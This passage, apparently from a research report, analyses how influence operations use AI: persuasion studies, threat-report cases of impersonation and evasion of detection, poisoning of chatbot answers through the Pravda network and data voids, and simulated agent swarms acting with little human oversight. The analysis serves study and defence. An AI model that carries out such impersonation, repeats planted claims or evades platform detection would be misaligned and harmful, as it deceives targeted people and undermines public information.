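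Participants could hardly tell when they were being misled. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

Many influence operations try to get people to do something, such as join a protest, but a change of opinion may not lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address.

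The two experiments included 14,779 British adults. A conversation about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat. The conversations averaged seven minutes.

The settings that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Of eight strategies, arguing from facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting people to sign, although it still raised signing by 16 percentage points. The best approach for getting signatures let the model combine all the strategies, and raised signing by 24 points. A chatbot tuned on opinion surveys may therefore be less effective at getting people to act.

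Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. An operator trying to gather protesters may only need to find people who already agree and urge them to attend.

### Personal data and microtargeting

Microtargeting means using data about people to fit a message to a small group or even one person. Many people fear that a chatbot with access to someone's profile could find the one argument that person can't resist. The main evidence for this comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 Americans debated subjects such as school uniforms for about ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

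Given these facts, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with an ordinary human opponent. When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive one 64% of the time. Without the facts, it did not differ significantly from a human in persuasiveness. People who received the facts did no better than people who didn't, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to use them.

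The estimate is imprecise, since the true increase in odds could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%. The debate format also had the odd result that, in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants moved on average towards the side they had been told to defend. So GPT-4 outperformed human opponents who, on average, pushed people further from the position they were arguing for. Opinions were measured immediately after the debate, so we can't tell whether the changes lasted.

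Larger experiments found a much smaller benefit from personalisation. The *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising conversations, including training models on participants' demographic details and political views. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that messages tailored to the recipient were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. It also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, which conflicts with the much larger *Science* study.

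The length of the replies may explain the difference, though nobody has tested this directly. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it could not win by presenting many facts. Choosing the right argument may matter more when there is room for only one. Salvi and colleagues suspect that personal data changed which issues GPT-4 raised, because its writing style stayed much the same.

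A chatbot can also personalize a conversation without a profile, because people reveal their concerns as they talk. A database of personal data may therefore add little. If so, restricting access to such data would limit persuasive chatbots less than many people hope, since a well-informed general argument already achieves most of the persuasive effect.

Profiles may still help operators decide whom to contact. The petition results suggest that a list of sympathisers would help anyone organising a protest, even if every person on it got the same message. The experiments used fairly limited data, such as age and party, so they can't show what a model could do with years of someone's private messages.

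### From paid surveys to real targets

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part in a study, and nearly all were paid. In the *Science* study, participants could leave after two turns and keep their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, which suggests that many found the conversation interesting. They had already set aside the time, though, whereas a stranger who gets an unexpected political message can ignore it. Rand calls getting people to engage at all a high bar.

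Many participants also knew or guessed that they were talking with an AI. Lin and colleagues told theirs, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) adds that these participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Salvi and colleagues didn't tell theirs, but about three-quarters of those who faced GPT-4 guessed correctly. This may matter less than it seems. The 2026 comparison with expert humans, which also didn't tell participants, found large effects, and earlier research it cites found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

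Suspicion about the chatbot's motives may matter more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. In an election, opponents and journalists would be eager to warn voters that a chatbot was biased. Voters also hear from the other side, whereas participants in these experiments usually heard one argument and then answered the question.

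A simple calculation shows how much depends on engagement:

average shift among people contacted = share who have the conversation × shift per conversation

Suppose an operator sends a private message to 100,000 people. The engagement rates below are invented, because no public study gives a reliable rate for covert political chats. The calculation uses GPT-4.5's shift of 10.5 points per conversation, assumes that 40% of that shift lasts a month, and applies the larger petition result to everyone who talks.

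| Share who have a full conversation | Conversations | Average shift at once | Average shift after a month | Extra petition signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 500 | 0.05 points | 0.02 points | About 100 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 0.21 points | 0.08 points | About 400 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1.05 points | 0.42 points | About 2,000 |

If 2% of the people contacted have a conversation, a large effect in the laboratory shrinks to an average of a fifth of a point across everyone contacted. Those 2,000 conversations would shift opinion by the same total amount as about 3,000 people reading GPT-4.5's 200-word message. One of the "Fish Food" tweets had more than 150,000 views, so a popular account could match the chat campaign if only one viewer in 50 read a message of that length properly. An existing audience may therefore still be more useful than greater persuasive skill for changing opinions on a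 large scale.

The result could be enough for an operator who needs only a few hundred people to act. Four hundred extra signatures could matter to a town council, and 400 people at a protest could matter even more, although attending one takes much more effort than signing a petition. The table also leaves out platforms' limits on unsolicited messages and the chance that someone reports the account.

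Real operators have some advantages that the experiments didn't give the AI. They can return to the same person for months, though nobody has established whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect. They can also pretend to be someone the target already trusts, whereas the persuader was a stranger in every conversation in the 2026 comparison.

### The operation that imitated an activist

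Anthropic found one operation that exploited that kind of trust, the network linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK. The operators told a shared AI agent to clone a real activist's personal Telegram account. They had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to learn how he wrote, told it in Persian that it was now him, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that AI was helping to write the messages.

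The agent imitated his style. The operators also filled long-term memory files in each of its workspaces with banned words, approved sources and advice on avoiding detection, so that the agent could continue without a person directing every session. The operation also analysed 51,944 archived messages and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. It sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once through the impersonation accounts.

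The wider network collected material from over 500 social media channels and grouped people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. Anthropic thinks this was probably meant to help the operators tailor their messages. It also describes recruitment inside Iran as one of the operation's aims. Arrest histories may be useful for recruitment mainly in deciding whom to approach.

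A human impersonator could have done this for a few contacts after reading enough of the activist's posts. AI made it practical to process thousands of posts quickly and keep up several conversations in the same voice. This plausibly lowered the cost and improved the quality of the impersonation, but Anthropic does not compare it with a human impersonator's work.

The effect on the contacts is unknown. Anthropic does not report how many conversations took place, how long they lasted, or whether anyone changed their mind, joined the organisation or passed on the false headline. The contacts might have found the messages much more persuasive than a stranger's because they trusted the activist, or they might have noticed something wrong and stopped replying.

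People in Iran who discuss opposition politics with someone they know may reveal things they would not tell a stranger, and the operation was keeping files on them. This put them at risk whether or not they were persuaded, and the persuasion experiments do not measure that harm.

A Chinese operation in the same threat report used conversation to recruit informants in Syria with access to Uyghur armed units. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in the regional dialect, translated the replies as they came in, and played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked whether the messages were convincing. The operator offered payment for information, which makes this closer to espionage than to an influence operation, but it is a clear example of AI letting someone hold a sustained conversation in a language they don't speak.

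### How laboratories test for manipulation

AI companies have disagreed about whether persuasion belongs among the most serious risks they test for. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the capabilities that call for extra precautions. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The company separately tests how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether those tactics work on people, since a model might use scare tactics that don't change what anyone does.

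How much persuasion counts as dangerous is a matter of judgement. A shift of 12.9 points after one conversation looks substantial, but 1.9 points some months later looks much less so. Measuring opinions straight after a chat could therefore make a model seem more dangerous than it is. A test that never tries repeated contact could also miss a real danger.

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, tracked persuasion alongside risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the tracked categories, saying that the framework was for a narrower class of severe harms and that persuasion did not meet the criteria. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune reported at the time that some outside researchers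 thought this was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive.

The later evidence partly supports both sides. The fading effects and the difficulty of getting people to talk support OpenAI's view that persuasion differs from a biological weapon, which could kill thousands of people at once. But OpenAI made its decision before the comparison with expert humans, and the case for regular testing is stronger for a model that can match champion debaters than it was for the models of 2023. The small Llama model also shows that operators may not need a service that a company can monitor.

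Refusals are unlikely to fill the gap. In the first of two experiments by Chen and colleagues, models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to argue the assigned side in every conversation. This is reasonable, because students, campaigners and curious voters have good reasons to ask for a one-sided argument about the minimum wage. But a covert operator can make the same request, and the model may be unable to tell the difference unless the operator also asks it to impersonate someone or hide who is behind the message.

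## Placing claims in the answers of chatbots and search tools

If a chatbot repeats an influence operation's version of a rumour to somebody who asks about it, the operation reaches a person who may never have seen its posts. The operator doesn't need an account, followers or a conversation with that person. The same can happen with the AI summaries that search engines now show above their links.

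### Training data and live retrieval

Developers train large language models (LLMs) on huge amounts of text, much of it copied from the web by automated programs. An operator who publishes a claim on enough pages may get it into that text, and a model may later repeat it. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, named this tactic "LLM grooming", according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*.

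Grooming is slow because the operator has to publish before the developer collects the text, then wait for the new model. The developer may also discard the pages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes filtering out sites under EU sanctions, including a large Russian network called Pravda. But filtering by web address can miss copies on other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors regularly cite Pravda sites, and developers often train models on Wikipedia. DFRLab raises this as a possible route but doesn't show that any model learned a claim that way.

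The best evidence that state-controlled text affects models comes from countries where the government controls the whole national press. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) summarises a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom. A covert operator with a few hundred websites has far less control over what is published.

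Retrieval is much faster. When a user asks about current events, the chatbot searches the web and the model writes an answer from the pages it finds. The operator's page only has to appear in the search results, so one published in the morning can affect answers by the evening. Retrieved pages can also shift answers on long-running disputes. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that when models drew on state media aimed at foreign audiences, their answers about territorial disputes differed more between languages.

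Live search seems to have made chatbots more useful but also easier to mislead. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that chatbots spread false claims in 35% of answers about controversial news in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*.

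### Why data voids are easiest to exploit

A chatbot that searches for a well-covered subject will find news reports and fact-checks alongside any planted page, but in a data void it may find only the planted page. In the invented Eastmere case, the BBC has never mentioned the compound in the water, so the operator has no BBC coverage to outrank. A chatbot asked about the compound would find little besides the fake newspaper's own articles.

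Some voids exist because a subject is obscure, while others last only the few hours between a claim's appearance and a reporter's first check of it. NPR reports that Morgan Wack, who led the study of DC Weekly, has found that AI tools give more inaccurate information when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checks can greatly improve a model's answers once the fact-checks enter its training data.

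### The Pravda network

Pravda, also known as Portal Kombat, is a network of websites that republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and official statements. In early 2025 it had about 150 sites, roughly 40 of them in Russian with domain names referring to regions of Ukraine, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Decode39's *Claude's propaganda blind spot and the fake Meloni quotes* reports that it had nearly 300 by spring 2026. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or almost 10,000 a day.

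Very few people read the Pravda network's pages. Some get about 1,000 visitors a month, whereas the Russian state channel RT's website gets more than 14.4 million visits, according to DW. This small readership is the main reason for suspecting that Pravda's operators are writing for machines. It isn't conclusive, because copying and translating articles automatically costs so little that an operator might do it for almost any reason, including to impress whoever is paying.

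Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, say that the Pravda network deliberately targets chatbots. They quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan had reason to boast to officials, and his remark doesn't establish what Pravda's own operators intend. There is better evidence of intent for the Hanover Institute, the synthetic think tank with Israeli funding, which 404 Media describes as an attempt to influence AI search results.

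For their audit, Sadeghi and Blachez chose 15 false claims that Pravda sites had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Grok, with three kinds of prompt about each claim. On average, the chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time.

This figure became the standard evidence for LLM grooming, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users get such answers. In an earlier audit, NewsGuard used neutral questions, leading questions that assumed the claim was true, and "malign actor" prompts that openly asked for disinformation. Only the neutral questions resemble what a curious voter would type. The malign actor prompts test whether a chatbot will write propaganda on request.

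### How the choice of questions changes the rate

Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a much lower figure. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used it to support the claim.

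Whether a chatbot cited Pravda depended heavily on the question. Three of the 13 questions were about well-known claims, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. Five came from NewsGuard's audit, and five used details found only in Pravda stories, such as the claim that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing Pravda | Share |
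|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims | 96 | 0 | 0% |
| NewsGuard's questions | 160 | 14 | 9% |
| Details found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 | 12.5% |

The 8% average therefore partly depends on how many questions of each type the researchers chose. It also combines very different results for each chatbot. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited Pravda and Grok cited it six times, so the other 28 answers that cited it came from Copilot, which gave 104 answers in total (27%).

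Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the citations better than grooming does. They argue that successful grooming would produce citations on all kinds of subjects, and that an operator trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure stories instead of copying everything. The evidence for voids is good, but both explanations could be true, because an operator can flood the web and succeed only where nobody else has written anything. Citations show what a chatbot retrieved but not whether its model absorbed a claim in training, so the study is weaker evidence against grooming by that route.

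Newer audits again give very different rates. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 recent false narratives spread by Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them. The chatbots clearly debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time, and NPR counted every other answer, including muddled ones, as a failure. When asked about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Its answer didn't mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph.

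Another audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), found that Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time, compared with 53% for Chinese chatbots. Most of the gap arose because the Chinese chatbots often refused to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, which leaves users uninformed but doesn't spread the claims.

The newest audit found the highest rate of repetition. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026), the Global Disinformation Index looked for subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites covered and mainstream outlets didn't. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a false or contested claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. But "repeated" includes answers that named the Russian source and warned that nobody had confirmed the claim. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the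 answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all answers.

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. The answers ranged from a statement that there was no evidence to a plain yes.

| Audit | Questions | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | Claims spread by Pravda, three kinds of prompt | Repeating the claim | 33% |
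| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, from well-known to obscure | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| NPR, July 2026 | Recent state-backed falsehoods, neutral and leading | Anything short of a clear debunk | About 25% |
| Lin and Blachez, August 2026 | Pro-China falsehoods | Failing to debunk, including refusals | 24% Western, 53% Chinese |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects chosen because they were data voids | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |

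These figures can't be read as a trend, because the questions, chatbots and scoring all changed. They suggest, though, that an operator has a poor chance of getting a claim into answers on well-covered subjects and a much better chance on subjects that few sources cover.

GDI also tried blocking 191 suspect sites from Claude's search results. The sites turned up for 30 of 34 matched answers without the block and for only one with it. About as many answers agreed with the claim either way, possibly because the claims had already spread to other pages, though the test was small.

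### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted two videos about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate. In them, a man calling himself Zyon Lewis falsely accused Talarico, a former teacher, of sexually assaulting him at school in 2012. The real Zyon Lewis, a former pupil of Talarico's, told Lead Stories (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026) that he was not the man in the videos and that Talarico had never abused him, and called the footage "very bad AI". A detection tool rated both videos more than 99% likely to be AI-generated.

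Graphika, Clemson University and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue attributed the videos to Storm-1516, the Russian campaign behind the stories about Zelenskyy's purchases, according to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026). In 2024, Storm-1516 had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president.

The videos had more than 850,000 views within a day, the threat intelligence company Alethea told *The New York Times*. Almost 24 hours after they appeared, NewsGuard asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the matter.

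The timing created a data void. When Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News on 21 October, it found no report of the accusation by an established outlet. The question was also hard to answer in one word. A fake account had accused Talarico, so "no" would have been wrong, but "yes" alone would have been seriously misleading. A good answer had to explain that the accuser was an impostor, or at least that the only source was an anonymous account.

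Fact-checkers and X responded quickly. Lead Stories and NewsGuard published fact-checks on 21 October, and X suspended the account. Google and Microsoft did not reply to NewsGuard's request for comment, and there appears to be no public record of when, or whether, their chatbots stopped repeating the claim.

Other cases show that AI answers may change or stay wrong after a false claim is exposed. After NPR's test, Google said some of the answers had already changed, and Microsoft's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for the failed questions NPR had shared with the company. But Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models both before and after publishing articles on the claims.

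### How many people saw such answers

Nobody outside the companies knows how many people received the false answers about Talarico. NewsGuard's researchers got them by questioning the tools, which shows that the tools could give these answers, but not that voters saw them. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at about 900 million people a week, but very few of them will ask about a particular Russian story on a particular day. Google similarly called NPR's questions "rare".

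Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred of the video's 850,000 views led somebody to ask an AI tool about the accusation, and that a third of those people got an answer that repeated it. That would be about 2,800 people, far fewer than watched the video. The true figure could be higher, because a search engine may show an AI summary to somebody who only searched for the candidate's name.

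Those few thousand people might matter more than the same number of viewers. Somebody who asks whether a rumour is true is still undecided, and a false confirmation comes from a tool with no obvious stake in the election. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to run the American government's centre on foreign influence, argues that this gives the claim more authority than it would have in a post. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have surveyed people who received such answers.

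Operators can also target ordinary search, which returned Kremlin propaganda on poorly covered subjects long before chatbots existed. NPR compared how often chatbots, AI summaries and search results left a falsehood completely unchallenged, which for search results meant that every relevant link on the first page repeated it. Chatbots did so less often than search results, and AI summaries did so more often. Operators may therefore find it harder to mislead people who switch from search to a chatbot, but easier to mislead those who read only the AI summary.

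Uplift at this stage therefore looks small on most subjects but may be large in the first hours of a new story. It may be greatest for outlets with very few visitors. NewsGuard found that Copilot answered a question about a petition against Taiwan's president by citing AmigoNews.net, one of 13 fake news sites reportedly controlled by the Chinese government. An operator who already runs such sites pays nothing extra when a chatbot cites one, so even a low success rate may be worthwhile. Alyukov and colleagues have asked AI companies to publish aggregate data on how people use their chatbots, which would make it possible to estimate how many readers operators gain this way.

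## Running the operation, avoiding detection and measuring results

Running an influence operation involves telling staff what to post, keeping each persona's life story consistent, preventing accounts from exposing one another, and reporting to whoever is paying. For most of this work, the best alternative to AI is an experienced administrator with a spreadsheet. A large operation probably already employs several such administrators, so AI should help most when one person is working alone.

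Operators with staff also use AI to manage them. Anthropic found that, in the Central African Republic, the person preparing material for Radio Lengo Songo used Claude for job descriptions, a three-strike dismissal process, and contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The operator scored employees' articles and asked Claude whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scores, the operator kept the weighting but gave it a neutral label.

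According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the users behind "Data Center Bandwagon", the Chinese campaign about American electricity bills, asked ChatGPT for help with routine tasks. They requested code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, and had it extract usernames and format data for worksheets. Outsiders never see this work, so they may underestimate how much AI contributes to it.

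### China's "cyber special operations"

The most detailed account of how a large operation runs comes from the ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. This person mainly asked the model to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns against the Chinese state's opponents at home and abroad.

In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and became Japan's prime minister later that month. Under the six-part plan, operators would spread negative comments about her, attack her position on immigration, stir up complaints about the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, and direct anger at American tariffs to distract people from relations with China. They would also post favourable comments about conditions in Inner Mongolia.

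ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of October, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered the first five themes but not Inner Mongolia. The user claimed that the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support and launched several hashtags, including one that means "right-wing symbiont".

Because the hashtag was rare, OpenAI's investigators could look for it online. They found small numbers of posts using it from late October on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, alongside memes on the themes in the plan. In November, accounts posted the same memes with a more idiomatic version of the hashtag, so the operators had apparently launched the first one without asking a fluent speaker. None of this material seems to have come from OpenAI's models.

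Hardly anyone saw the campaign's posts. Its YouTube videos had at most four views each, and its most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. The user recorded that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days, so some posts with larger audiences may have disappeared before OpenAI looked.

The status reports also covered much older and broader work. OpenAI matched some of it to public evidence, but for much of the rest, the only evidence is the user's own account.

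| What the user claimed | What OpenAI could establish |
|---|---|
| The campaign against Takaichi went ahead | Matching hashtags, memes and themes on several platforms |
| One province had 300 operators, and other provinces had similar teams | No independent confirmation |
| Teams had experimented with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 | No confirmation, though other users in China had sought to use open-weight models |
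| A website published personal details of more than 20 dissidents | A site with the same unusual name, which OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in 2024 |
| Operators spread false news of the dissident Jie Lijian's death | Voice of America had reported such a campaign in 2023, and an X account posted an obituary at the time |
| Operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident | No confirmation |
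| Harassment made some dissidents post less or give up | No confirmation, and the accounts of three named targets were still active in November 2025 |

In one update, the user recorded that the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, had drawn more than 300 shares or comments. This is more believable than most internal figures because it is unflattering. Some of the shares may have come from the operation itself, which claimed to have thousands of accounts that could share the posts.

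Writing the posts can hardly have been the bottleneck. If all 300 operators had shared the work, each would have needed about 11 hours at 15 posts an hour, the rate in the worked example of Musser's cost model.

View counts are also a poor measure of harm, because much of the work targeted individuals. The user described officers who put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed the posters, and shared the pictures online. A campaign like that can frighten a family into silence even if nobody else sees it.

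### How one operator can do without a team

A language model normally starts each conversation without any record of earlier ones, so the operator has to explain the task again. Persistent memory avoids this by storing the instructions in a file that the software adds to every session. A short program, or script, can then send the model requests in a fixed format, collect the answers and pass them to the next step.

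One person used persistent memory to run an operation that Anthropic linked with high confidence to United Arab Emirates officials. The operator worked through an AI persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform. In hundreds of sessions, Claude received the same mission from a master doctrine file: "a coordinated transatlantic and regional operation to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally".

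This kept five lines of work coordinated. The operator managed about 300 inauthentic influencer accounts, ran the front group using a stolen Swiss identity, and wrote the testimony intended for the UN Human Rights Council. The operator also compiled personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists, and prepared dossiers on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

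The operator used the doctrine file constantly, but it may not have saved much time. If briefing an assistant took ten minutes, doing it 300 times would take 50 hours, a little more than a working week. The secrecy of working alone may have mattered more. GoLaxy's files apparently became public because an employee was unhappy about pay, and someone working alone has no colleagues who could leak files. The UAE operation still cost money, because the operator also funded the network that amplified its material.

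In Kenya, a single operator used a much simpler template. The operator gave Claude a topic, talking points and hashtags, and asked for exactly 50 tweets that would look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking up before the 2027 election. In several sessions, the tweets came with a button for copying all 50 at once.

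The operator used the same template to advertise retail brands, with a link in every fifth post. Someone who already sells fake endorsements to retailers can sell them to politicians with very little extra work. At 15 posts an hour, writing 50 tweets by hand would take over three hours, so AI clearly saved labour. But Anthropic found that the tweets reached only fake accounts and local influencers on one platform, and it found no evidence of government involvement.

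An agent's memory can also replace some of the coordination within a team. Members of the network linked to the exiled Iranian group MEK shared an AI agent, and one of them loaded the movement's founding doctrine into its memory as "strategic base data" for the others. Anthropic notes that with such a central set-up, the people producing content don't need to coordinate or even know who the others are. In the MEK-linked network, the agent replaced some instructions between colleagues, but managers and an approval committee still judged the results.

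### Swarms of AI agents

Some researchers expect AI to take over the coordination as well. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a policy article that *Science* published in 2026, describes groups of AI-controlled agents that keep their identities and memories over time. The agents pursue a shared goal in different voices, adapt to how people respond, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms. Such a swarm could test many versions of a message and spread the most successful ones faster than a human team could.

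The article contrasts this with the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. It presents that campaign as an example of how cost and slow human work limit an operation. But the agency also failed to reach most users, and it is unclear how more agents would solve this problem unless they could win followers of their own.

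The article's claims about harm are explicitly conditional. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, find "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first, because people bring local knowledge and trusted accounts. They also set out four levels of automation:

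1. People use AI to write, translate or vary messages.
2. People direct a set of AI-supported personas with different identities.
3. Agents change their messages or targets in response to results, with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and share out the work themselves.

The Kenyan operation fits the first level, and the UAE operation roughly fits the second. The MEK-linked agent came closer to the third because it needed less supervision, but Anthropic doesn't report that the agent chose new targets or changed tactics by itself.

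Researchers have studied the higher levels in simulations. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) put 50 agents on an imitation of X. Ten were operators told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users with profiles based on real Twitter accounts, and half of those 40 sympathised with the campaign.

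The researchers varied what the operators knew. Some groups knew only their goal, while others also knew who their teammates were. In a third version, the operators reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed new tactics, which a separate agent condensed into a shared plan. Each version ran three times, for 50 rounds each time.

| Average result | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning |
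|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity of operators' posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Similarity of ordinary users' posts | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary users' re-shares per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Telling the agents who their teammates were improved coordination almost as much as letting them plan together. Orlando and colleagues stress that they gave the agents no coordination guidelines, but their appendix says the prompt identifying teammates added "explicit instructions for coordination", which makes the result less surprising. The campaign's audience did not become more diverse, and the number of comments per post barely changed.

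All 50 agents ran on the same model, Llama 3.3, so the simulated public may have responded to the operators more readily than people would. With only 50 accounts, a small group could also dominate the conversation in a way it couldn't on a real platform.

*IO Factory* simulated a much larger population and a complete campaign in ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation. A manager agent guided 1,000 operators, who posted among 10,000 civilians. Over 13 pairs of runs, the campaign raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by about 0.13 points each on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with runs without operators. A separate campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points.

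These shifts are small and depend on the researchers' assumptions about persuasion. Whenever a civilian saw a relevant post, a language model rated how persuasive it was. The software then multiplied that rating by the civilian's trust in the source and several other weights to calculate the change in opinion. The campaign also had one operator for every ten civilians, which would mean a million operators in a country of 10 million people. The paper warns against treating the results as estimates of real persuasion.

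Some of the researchers behind *IO Factory* also wrote the *Science* article and the paper on levels of automation, so the three works are not independent assessments of the threat. Their predictions go well beyond what AI companies have reported from real operations:

| Capability | Real operations | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping instructions between sessions | The UAE and MEK-linked operations | Both simulations |
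| Producing content without a person directing each session | The MEK-linked agent and the scripts in Bangladesh | Both simulations |
| Agents deciding for themselves which teammates to amplify | No documented case | Orlando and colleagues |
| Agents revising a campaign's tactics after seeing results | No documented case | Both simulations |
| A coordinated group of agents changing opinions | No measurement on real people | *IO Factory*, under its own rules |

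An undetected swarm could exist, particularly one built on open-weight models. But hackers have already let Claude carry out successive steps of an attack largely by itself, so technical limits alone probably don't explain why no comparable influence operation has been found. A hacking agent gets immediate feedback on whether it has got into a system, while the feedback for an agent trying to change opinions is much vaguer.

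### Hiding coordination and leaving new traces

Platforms find coordinated accounts largely by looking for similarities that would be unlikely among strangers, such as identical wording or posting times. AI can reword posts and give each persona its own tone and interests, and software can give each account a different routine, so that simple comparisons don't link the accounts.

Operators also try to hide that they used AI. Anthropic found that they asked Claude to remove typical signs of machine-written text and deleted code names from documents before delivery. They hid their access to Claude by using foreign phone numbers, switching accounts and using services that masked their location.

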